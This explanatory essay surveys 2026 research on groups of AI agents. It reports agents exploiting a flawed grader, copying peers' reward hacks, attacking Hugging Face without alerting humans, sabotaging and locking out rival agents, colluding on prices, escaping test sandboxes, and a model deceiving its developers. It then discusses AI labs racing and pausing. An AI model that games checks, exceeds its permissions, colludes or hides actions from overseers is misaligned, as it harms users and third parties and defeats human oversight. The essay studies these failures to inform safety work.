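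The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which 100 agents were asked to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean. All the agents ran on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each had its own persona. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. The system added every proof that the automatic grader accepted to this library. The instructions forbade cheating and said it would earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this.

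In the first hour the agents proved 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and 27 minutes later the grader had accepted false proofs of all the rest. The cheating spread mainly through the library. Agents looking there for good technique found the false proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and saved the method in their own notes.

About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw without hesitation. Another 5% refused at first but changed their minds. One did so after deciding that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since others had cheated and nothing had happened to them. The rules added to the pressure to cheat, because each conjecture went permanently to whoever first submitted an accepted proof, leaving honest agents with fewer problems to work on every time another agent cheated.

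About 24% of the agents objected to the cheating, although nobody had asked them to look for it. One audited the library and told three others that the proofs they couldn't follow contained no mathematics. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and left the simulation. Others staged a boycott or demanded that the organisers take back the credit and reopen the problems. The remaining 62% never noticed, and kept working on real proofs until no conjectures were left.

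The objectors could warn, complain or refuse to take part, but they couldn't remove a false proof or reopen a problem. They sent their complaints to an address they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read the messages until the researchers saw them after the run.

These results support mutual correction more than they first appear to. Of the 38 agents in 100 that noticed the cheating, 24 opposed it, so a vote among them would have gone against it. The agents were all copies of one model, which suggests that different personas and experiences can be enough to produce critics. Paglieri and colleagues point out that the cheating and the resistance used the same channels, so cutting off communication would also have removed the audit.

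They also argue that a better grader alone would not be enough, because determined cheats would keep looking for the next flaw. They compare the library to the shared resources that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, such as fisheries and pastures. In their view, the users of such a resource need penalties that grow with repeated offences and a way to make their own rules.

### How one cheat becomes many

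The DeepMind run couldn't show how many of the agents that cheated would have found the flaw on their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured the influence of other agents directly in 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Most ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

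Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. To pass, it had to break an explicit rule. Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
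| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat too. In another experiment, most agents copied a cheat that an automatic label marked as rejected.

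Vaid offers two explanations. One is that agents treat the system's acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. When lone agents were told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw neither this statement nor any teammates' work. The other is that agents learn how to cheat by seeing it done, which would explain why they also copy cheats that the system has rejected. If both are right, rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still learn the method if the cheat stays on display.

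To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem there was no cheating in 3,055 submissions, so one cheating agent doesn't always lead others to cheat.

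Whether an agent reports cheating or copies it depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse in a study at Meta, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed the small models' work to 14 other models. After seeing three examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69% and GPT-5.5 in 1%. However, when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it went on to cheat about 15% of the time.

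Using different models does not by itself stop faults from spreading through a population of agents. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating spread from one developer's model to another's, from weak models to much stronger ones, and from agents that wrote plans to agents that only carried them out.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating will grow as agents learn from one another in a chain. Suppose that each agent sees *k* submissions that passed the tests, and that only a small share of these are cheats. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the *k*, and *u* the chance that it solves the problem honestly when it sees none. At each step, the share of cheats among passing submissions is multiplied by about

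*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

If *k* = 5, θ = 10% and *u* = 80%, *R* is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If the problems are harder and *u* is only 25%, *R* is 2 and the share of cheats doubles at each step. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on hard problems there is too little honest work to dilute the cheats. This fits the DeepMind run, in which cheating took over once the agents had run out of conjectures they could solve honestly. The formula assumes that nobody cheats without an example, so it would understate cheating among agents like Vaid's, some of which cheated without one.

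### Trusting the wrong source and following the majority

Agents can also spread mistakes without breaking any rule. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by carefully comparing them, but nobody had warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

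Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents would listen to a lone dissenter. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact in favour of the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. After discussion, a majority chose correctly in about 85% of groups running on Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% of groups running on other models, which is below the 50% that tossing a coin would give.

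Making agents generally more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make it harder for the lone dissenter to persuade the others. People handle this problem with institutions that treat sources differently. A trader has a reputation to lose, a court gives less weight to testimony from someone with an interest in the case, and a reviewer can challenge an author's claims. Anthropic notes that agents so far have no reputation, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers them.

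De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the earlier conformity experiments from meaningless options to 100 pairs of real opinions, mostly on social and political questions. They added a model's own leaning, *h*, to the formula for the chance that an agent picks the first option:

½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

Suppose the strength of conformity, β, is 2 and 95% of the group holds the second opinion, so the first opinion's lead, *m*, is −0.9. If the model leans slightly towards the first opinion (*h* = 0.1), an agent asked to choose again picks that opinion only 4% of the time, and the group stays where it is. If the leaning is stronger (*h* = 0.5), the agent picks it 17% of the time, and the group drifts back to the first opinion, which its members would favour on their own.

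A group of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT. For one such pair, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept the opinion that the 35 agents had introduced.

De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes misaligned, by which they mean only that the group held a view that went against its members' own leanings. As in the earlier experiments, the agents had nothing at stake, and an agent that yields to the group on a political label might still refuse to help with something dangerous. But the experiment does show that a group can persist in a mistake after its cause is gone, so removing a faulty agent may not undo the damage.

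### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of agents did considerable harm and none of them raised the alarm. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test and intended them to work separately. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and pooled their findings. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many recognised that this was outside their task. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that agents considered telling a human in only six of 1,300 transcripts, and didn't do so in any of them.

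Fewer of OpenAI's agents may have objected than in the DeepMind run, where a quarter did, because the group contained few potential critics. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The two groups' interests may also have differed. In the DeepMind run each false proof took a problem away from the honest agents, whereas OpenAI's agents had much to gain from one another's discoveries.

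OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, so the incident is weak evidence about how often ordinary agents would do this. Still, some agents cited their peers' ongoing attacks as a reason to continue, which is the kind of influence Vaid later measured. Anderson mentions a more reassuring result from Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied ideas that spread from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce at present.

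### Whether mixed groups correct more errors

A group of different models ought to catch more mistakes than a group of copies, which tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 copies on a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name. Some experiments suggest that groups of different models do catch more mistakes.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, had groups of three agents answer hard mathematics problems, read one another's answers and revise their own. When all three agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, 89% of the changes they made in the first revision led to a wrong answer. The figure was 35% when an honest agent running gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the Llama agents, and 90% when the researchers told the gpt-oss agent to argue for a wrong answer. By the end of the debate, the honest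 agents were right 42% of the time in the all-Llama group, 71% in the group with the honest gpt-oss agent and 22% in the group with the gpt-oss agent arguing for a wrong answer.

Someone adding a different model to a group may not know whether it is trustworthy. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the probability of hostility above which adding the model does more harm than good. On their measure of harmful changes, an honest model improves matters by 53.9 percentage points and a hostile one worsens them by 0.9, so the break-even probability is 53.9/(53.9 + 0.9), or 98%. This is too optimistic, because the all-Llama group's changes were already so bad that they could hardly get worse. On final accuracy, an honest model adds 29 points and a hostile one subtracts 20, so the break-even probability is 59%.

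Including a different model also helped when one member of the group was already hostile. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that both honest agents had answered correctly at the start. When the honest agents and the hostile one were all copies of Llama, at least one honest agent abandoned the right answer on 31% of these problems. Replacing one honest copy with gpt-oss cut this to 6%. Some of the improvement may come from gpt-oss's own resistance to bad arguments, since it was then one of the two honest agents.

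It is hard to tell whether gpt-oss helped because it was different or because it was better at mathematics. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) suggests that ability mattered more. When a Qwen model debated hard arithmetic problems with copies of itself, the group was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 33.7% for mixed groups of Qwen and Llama models. Members of the mixed groups also gave in to one another about as often as the copies did. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also attributes differences between its mixed teams to the strength of their members, and finds no extra benefit from including more model families.

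Whether agents in a mixed group correct one another's errors or spread them depends on whom they believe. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, measured each agent's ability separately before letting the agents talk. Mixing models alone changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.0 percentage points on three sets of questions. Giving the most influence to the most able agents raised accuracy by as much as 5.0 points, while giving it to the weakest lowered accuracy by as much as 5.4. Agents were too ready to accept weak or wrong evidence from a high-status source. This is a problem for frontier research, where nobody has an answer key for working out which agent deserves the most influence.

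The experiments above lasted minutes or hours. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, which had to obtain enough energy to survive, could vote on rules and penalties, and had instructions not to steal, attack one another or commit arson. Four towns each ran on a single model and a fifth used all four models. The table combines their results with the totals for the single-model towns in Yetman (2026), *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*:

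| Town | Thefts, attacks and arson | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 237 | 3 |

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents and two agents from each of the other models. If each had committed as many crimes as the average agent in its own model's town, the total would have been about 260, close to the actual 237. On the same basis, five agents would have survived, but only three did. So there is little sign that mixing the models corrected the agents' behaviour overall.

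Individual models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. The share of Grok agents' actions that broke the rules fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but the two in the mixed town committed three, in over 8,000 actions. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The Grok agents may have learned restraint from calmer agents, or they may just have met less violence to respond to.

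Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, and the others failed to stop them even though the town could impose penalties. A proposal needed 70% of the votes to pass. The mixed town voted more than any other, but only slightly more than half of its votes were in favour, so its variety may have made it harder to act. Agents in the Claude town, by contrast, voted in favour 98% of the time, which made rules easy to pass but suggests that they seldom challenged one another. In 18 confirmed cases, more than in any other town, they also lied about being out of credits to get more from their neighbours, a shared fault that a count of crimes alone would have missed.

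These towns were small and used cheaper models than the best available. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run of each town and say that other runs had similar outcomes but different numbers.

### When correction worked

Checkers did best when they judged the work for themselves. Hu and colleagues assigned separate agents to accept or reject programs, and these agents blocked most of the cheats. But most of them let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed the automatic test. A checker that relies on the same faulty signal as the other agents is not independent, even if it runs on a different model. Anderson recommends that monitors should also come from a different model family than the agents they watch, because a situation that makes one copy of a model go wrong is likely to affect the other copies too.

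Objections worked best when they came early. In one of Vaid's experiments, an agent warned its team about the faulty test and reminded it of the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet ruled on a teammate's cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. A second warning also helped. In teams where one member had cheated and the system had not ruled on it, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. There were enough DeepMind objectors, but they only spoke up after the library was already full of accepted false proofs.

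An agent that objects to another's work doesn't need to persuade anyone if it can reject the work itself. When Hu and colleagues let checkers send programs back for revision, every checker reduced the number of cheats that got through, and several reduced it to almost none. Asking the agents that wrote the programs to review their own work also helped, but most still cheated sometimes. However, even the best checkers rejected some honest solutions.

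If every agent had a veto, the share of honest work wrongly blocked would rise quickly as the population grew. Suppose that each of 100 agents wrongly objects to 1% of honest proofs, independently of the others. At least one would object to 63% of them. If it took five objections to block a proof, the population would wrongly block only 0.3%. This protection would be weaker among copies of one model, which would tend to make the same wrong objections. The DeepMind run's 24 objectors could easily have met a threshold of five, but so could its 14 cheats if they had chosen to block honest proofs, and somebody outside the group would then have had to settle the dispute.

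For now, a person has to act on the agents' reports, and this is the least tested part of the case for mutual correction. In the DeepMind run, the agents used what they took to be a route to humans, but nobody was monitoring it. Even a person who checked it every half hour might have been too late. A system that stopped accepting proofs as soon as several agents reported a fault would have given people time to look. In the OpenAI incident, no agent tried to alert anyone, so a route to humans also needs agents that are willing to use it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault 84 times out of 84, which suggests that some models already are, at least when the fault is a broken test and the only consequence of reporting it is a failed task.

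## Conflict, collusion and racing between systems with different owners

Most of the agents described so far worked for a single organisation. When agents have different owners, they can cause harm even if each one does what its owner wants, because the owners want different things.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. This definition covers both wars and the overfishing of a shared lake. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

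Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers were to move right for an ambulance under the American rules and left under the Indian ones. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the extra training failed twice. Each copy followed the rules it was trained on, and the difference between those rules caused the failures.

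Their example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 models prevented collapse in only 54% of runs. Their example of collusion is pricing software at German petrol stations.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. If agents share a goal, one can announce a plan and the others have no reason to depart from it. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want from the group.

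### Three copies with incompatible orders

Anthropic tested conflict between AI systems in August 2026, after seeing something similar in real use. It asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

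Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised their actions as someone else's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all three agreed to stop. In the rest, the agents were still fighting after four hours.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In a typical truce, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They then removed the sabotage, left apology notes and asked a person to decide.

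These figures make the strongest models look more peaceful than they were, because Anthropic counts a run as a truce even when a model locks the others out first and restores their access later, as the Mythos models often did. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force sooner. A lockout of a few minutes does little harm to a test program but could do a great deal of harm to a power grid.

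Some of the truces also raise the question of whether the agents were loyal to their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents conceded gracefully and dropped their users' instructions. This is a small and harmless version of the bargains that Yudkowsky fears, in which AI systems settle a dispute on terms that no person helped set.

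The experiment gave agents different goals but matched each model only against copies of itself. An agent can more easily guess what an opponent wants if the opponent is a copy of itself, so agents from different developers may find it harder to make peace. Similarity isn't enough to ensure peace, though, since copies of Anthropic's oldest models mostly kept fighting each other.

### Sellers that fix prices

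Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a simulated market. They all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price for it and had instructions to maximise their own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so the sellers should undercut one another until the price is barely above wholesale.

When the selling agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. An overseer who read only the agents' private messages would have missed this price matching.

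In theory, collusion should get harder as the number of sellers grows. Suppose that *n* sellers keep the price high and divide a total profit of 1 in each round. A seller that undercuts the rest slightly gets nearly all the profit once, and then nothing, because the others cut their prices too. If the market has a probability *d* of continuing after each round, loyalty to the cartel is worth 1/(*n*(1 − *d*)) and cheating is worth about 1. Loyalty therefore pays if

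*d* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 67% for three sellers, 88% for eight and 99% for a hundred, which gives some support to the view that a large population is safer. But software that can change its prices every second is likely to play a very large number of rounds, so even the 99% threshold may be easy to meet as long as the sellers notice when one of them cheats.

Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to the agents' similarity, and the market met all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Anthropic reports no market in which the sellers came from different developers, so the experiment doesn't show that variety would have prevented the collusion.

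Similar agents don't always cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which hurt them all.

The sellers and the Mythos 5 programmers were both good at reaching agreements with rivals. An agreement saved everybody trouble in the fight over the program, but in the market it came at customers' expense. Training agents to be more cooperative could therefore make conflict rarer and collusion more common, unless the training also teaches them to consider people outside the agreement.

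### Crowding a shared resource

In a third setting, Anthropic's agents had to run jobs on a computer system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, so they wrote small programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Each agent had a reason to ask more often than the others, but none gained once they all increased their requests. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules for sharing, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

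Anthropic doesn't break down its pricing and queueing results by model, so they don't show whether more capable agents do better or worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examines this question for devices that share a scarce resource, such as charging stations or a hospital's wireless network. It finds that the answer depends on the capacity *C* divided by the number of agents *N*.

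In Johnson's main experiment, seven agents played the following game for 500 rounds:

1. Each agent sees how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds, but doesn't know *C* or *N* and can't talk to the others.
2. A small language model inside the agent predicts how many will try next.
3. The agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. Some agents tend to follow their model's forecast and some tend to do the opposite.
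4. If no more than *C* agents try, those that tried score a point and the others lose one. If more than *C* try, the resource is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

In the simplest population compared, identical agents ignore the forecast and decide at random, each trying with probability *C*/*N*. Johnson then added different models, the ability to learn from past scores, and the ability to sense and join agents that behave similarly.

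He gives the example of seven electric cars that share either two charging stations or five. With two stations, *C*/*N* is 0.29. If each car decides at random and tries to charge 2/7 of the time, three or more will try in 32% of rounds. The most sophisticated agents do worse because they usually split into a bloc of three that follows the forecast, a bloc of three that does the opposite, and one agent in neither bloc. Either bloc overloads the two stations whenever it tries to charge.

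With five stations, *C*/*N* is 0.71. The stations can now serve either bloc, even if the loner comes too, and because the blocs tend to arrive at different times, overloads almost disappear. Cars that choose at random, now trying 5/7 of the time, would still overload the stations in 36% of rounds. Johnson therefore recommends cheap, identical software when there are two stations, and varied models that learn when there are five. The two approaches do about equally well when *C*/*N* is near 0.5, and he found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

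Larger blocs cause larger swings in demand because their members move together. Johnson measures the swings by summing the squares of the bloc sizes. Two blocs of three and a single agent give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, while one bloc of seven gives 7² = 49. Splitting into groups therefore helps when places are scarce, because it prevents larger blocs from forming. When places are plentiful, it leaves some unused and makes overloads slightly more common. With 15 agents, the ability to form groups cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when *C*/*N* was 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points when *C*/*N* was 0.67.

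Johnson concludes that variety and learning both make overloads worse when resources are scarce. That is true compared with the coin-tossers, but the worst overloads under scarcity came from agents that learned and were all identical, because all seven could act as one herd. So if agents are going to learn anyway, it is better for them to differ.

The coin-tossers also have an advantage that Johnson doesn't stress, which is that somebody who knows both the capacity *C* and the number of agents *N* has to set their coins to *C*/*N*. Their success may be due more to good planning than to the agents' simplicity. In many real systems with different owners, nobody knows how many agents will take part.

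Johnson also found that when only one place was available, the most sophisticated population overloaded it 91.5% of the time, compared with 26% for coin-tossers, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of their rounds. The winners in an overload are the agents that held back, so the forecast-followers must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away. A car that did this would have avoided many wasted trips without getting much electricity, so Johnson's interpretation that individuals profit while the system fails needs care.

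The language models in the main experiment were tiny by current standards, and the game's software supplied the rules for forming groups. Johnson reports that when Mori and colleagues put GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game, the larger models did worse. In Anthropic's fight over the program, newer models did better, perhaps because they could leave one another messages. More intelligence may do little for agents unless they can tell one another what they want.

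### Evidence that rivalry speeds up the laboratories

AI companies also compete for the lead, which only one of them can hold. Some of the best evidence about how this affects them comes from their own staff. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because no such tools exist. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

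The pace of releases fits their account. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Gangwar (2026) calls this "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*.

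That doesn't prove that rivals caused the hurry, since a company without competitors would also want to start earning money from an expensive model. The Navier–Stokes run is clearer evidence, because OpenAI began it after hearing a rumour about somebody else's result. But that was a research project, so it is weak evidence about whether competition makes companies cut safety tests before a release.

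The gaps between the leading companies seem small. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game". OpenAI released three new models that same month. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, made their breakthrough on the fluid equations only three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished their proof.

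A small lead makes caution expensive. In the formal race model, a leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows. If a company is two months ahead, an 11-day pause uses up about a fifth of its lead, and if it is three weeks ahead, the same pause uses up half. (Being three weeks ahead on one problem isn't the same as being three weeks ahead overall, so the second figure may be too gloomy.)

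Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

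### Evidence that rivals also hold back

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 without waiting for other developers to do the same. It halted some development over the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Then, on 20 September, an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most advanced models, and decided not to restart the training run in which this happened. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted until 1 October.

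During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but it also took unauthorised actions. Gangwar adds that it tried to deceive the company's researchers.

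These decisions are hard to reconcile with the simplest model of a race, in which no company ever slows down alone. They are weaker evidence that companies will hold back when doing so would seriously hurt them. The second pause lasted less than two weeks and didn't affect ChatGPT or the other products OpenAI was selling. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, at a time when lawmakers were demanding action, and releasing a model that lies to its developers could have hurt the company more than holding it back.

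Anthropic slowed some of its work too. According to 北京商报, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. In July and August it had reviewed over 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models got out of the test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

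Having several developers may have helped here, because one company's failure gave the others a reason to look for the same fault. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. With a single developer, no other company would have similar systems to check, and the developer might find it easier to keep quiet about the failure.

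There is less evidence that rivals expose failures that a company would prefer to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly disclosed their own failures. The main exception came from Transluce, which evaluates AI systems and doesn't compete with either company. Condon reports that Transluce found agents, apparently belonging to OpenAI, that had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Independent evaluators could do this work whether there were ten developers or one, if they had access.

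Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

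### Whether competitors can agree to slow down

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies were saying they wanted to slow down together. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Amodei's essay followed within days, and Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

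Amodei wants to slow down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of agents might do. He worries that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

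Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, to let them check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and by November it had begun working with outside evaluators. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither possible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

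OpenAI made a similar proposal in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies could raise as safeguards improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

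Those omissions matter because a company's willingness to slow down may depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose that for each company:

- slowing down is worth 4 if all the others slow down too, and 0 if any of them races
- racing is worth 3 if all the others slow down, and 2 if any of them races

If *q* is the chance that all of a company's rivals slow down, the company's expected payoff is 4*q* from slowing down and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing down is better when *q* is above 2/3. If each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the rest, *q* is 73% with three rivals and 66% with four, so adding the fourth makes racing the better choice. If evaluators could raise each rival's chance of slowing down to 95%, *q* would be 81% with four rivals, and slowing down would be better again.

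But if being the only one to race were worth 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate the market, racing would be better whatever the others did. Trust would then not prevent racing unless there were also penalties for it. The leaders' public statements suggest that they see themselves in the first situation, although their actions so far fit both. A company in the second situation would also have strong reason to say the same thing while it kept racing.

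Karpf doubts that the companies should be the ones to decide. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let companies improve safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown on those terms would particularly benefit the leader, because it would make catching up harder.

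An agreement between competitors to hold back better products also looks a lot like the price-fixing in Anthropic's simulated market. Its supporters would say that, unlike price-fixing, it benefits the public, but the companies making the agreement are badly placed to judge that. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman ask for limits but still defend competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

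## Whether safety shown with a few agents holds for thousands

The slowdowns AI companies discussed in 2026 were mostly about limiting how capable the next models would be. A company could keep to such a limit and still run a thousand times as many copies of a model it already has. Nobody knows how safe that would be. According to Anderson, the safety reports developers publish with new models contain almost no tests of groups of agents. The exceptions are some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 and a business contest between agents called Vending-Bench Arena.

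### Why numbers might matter

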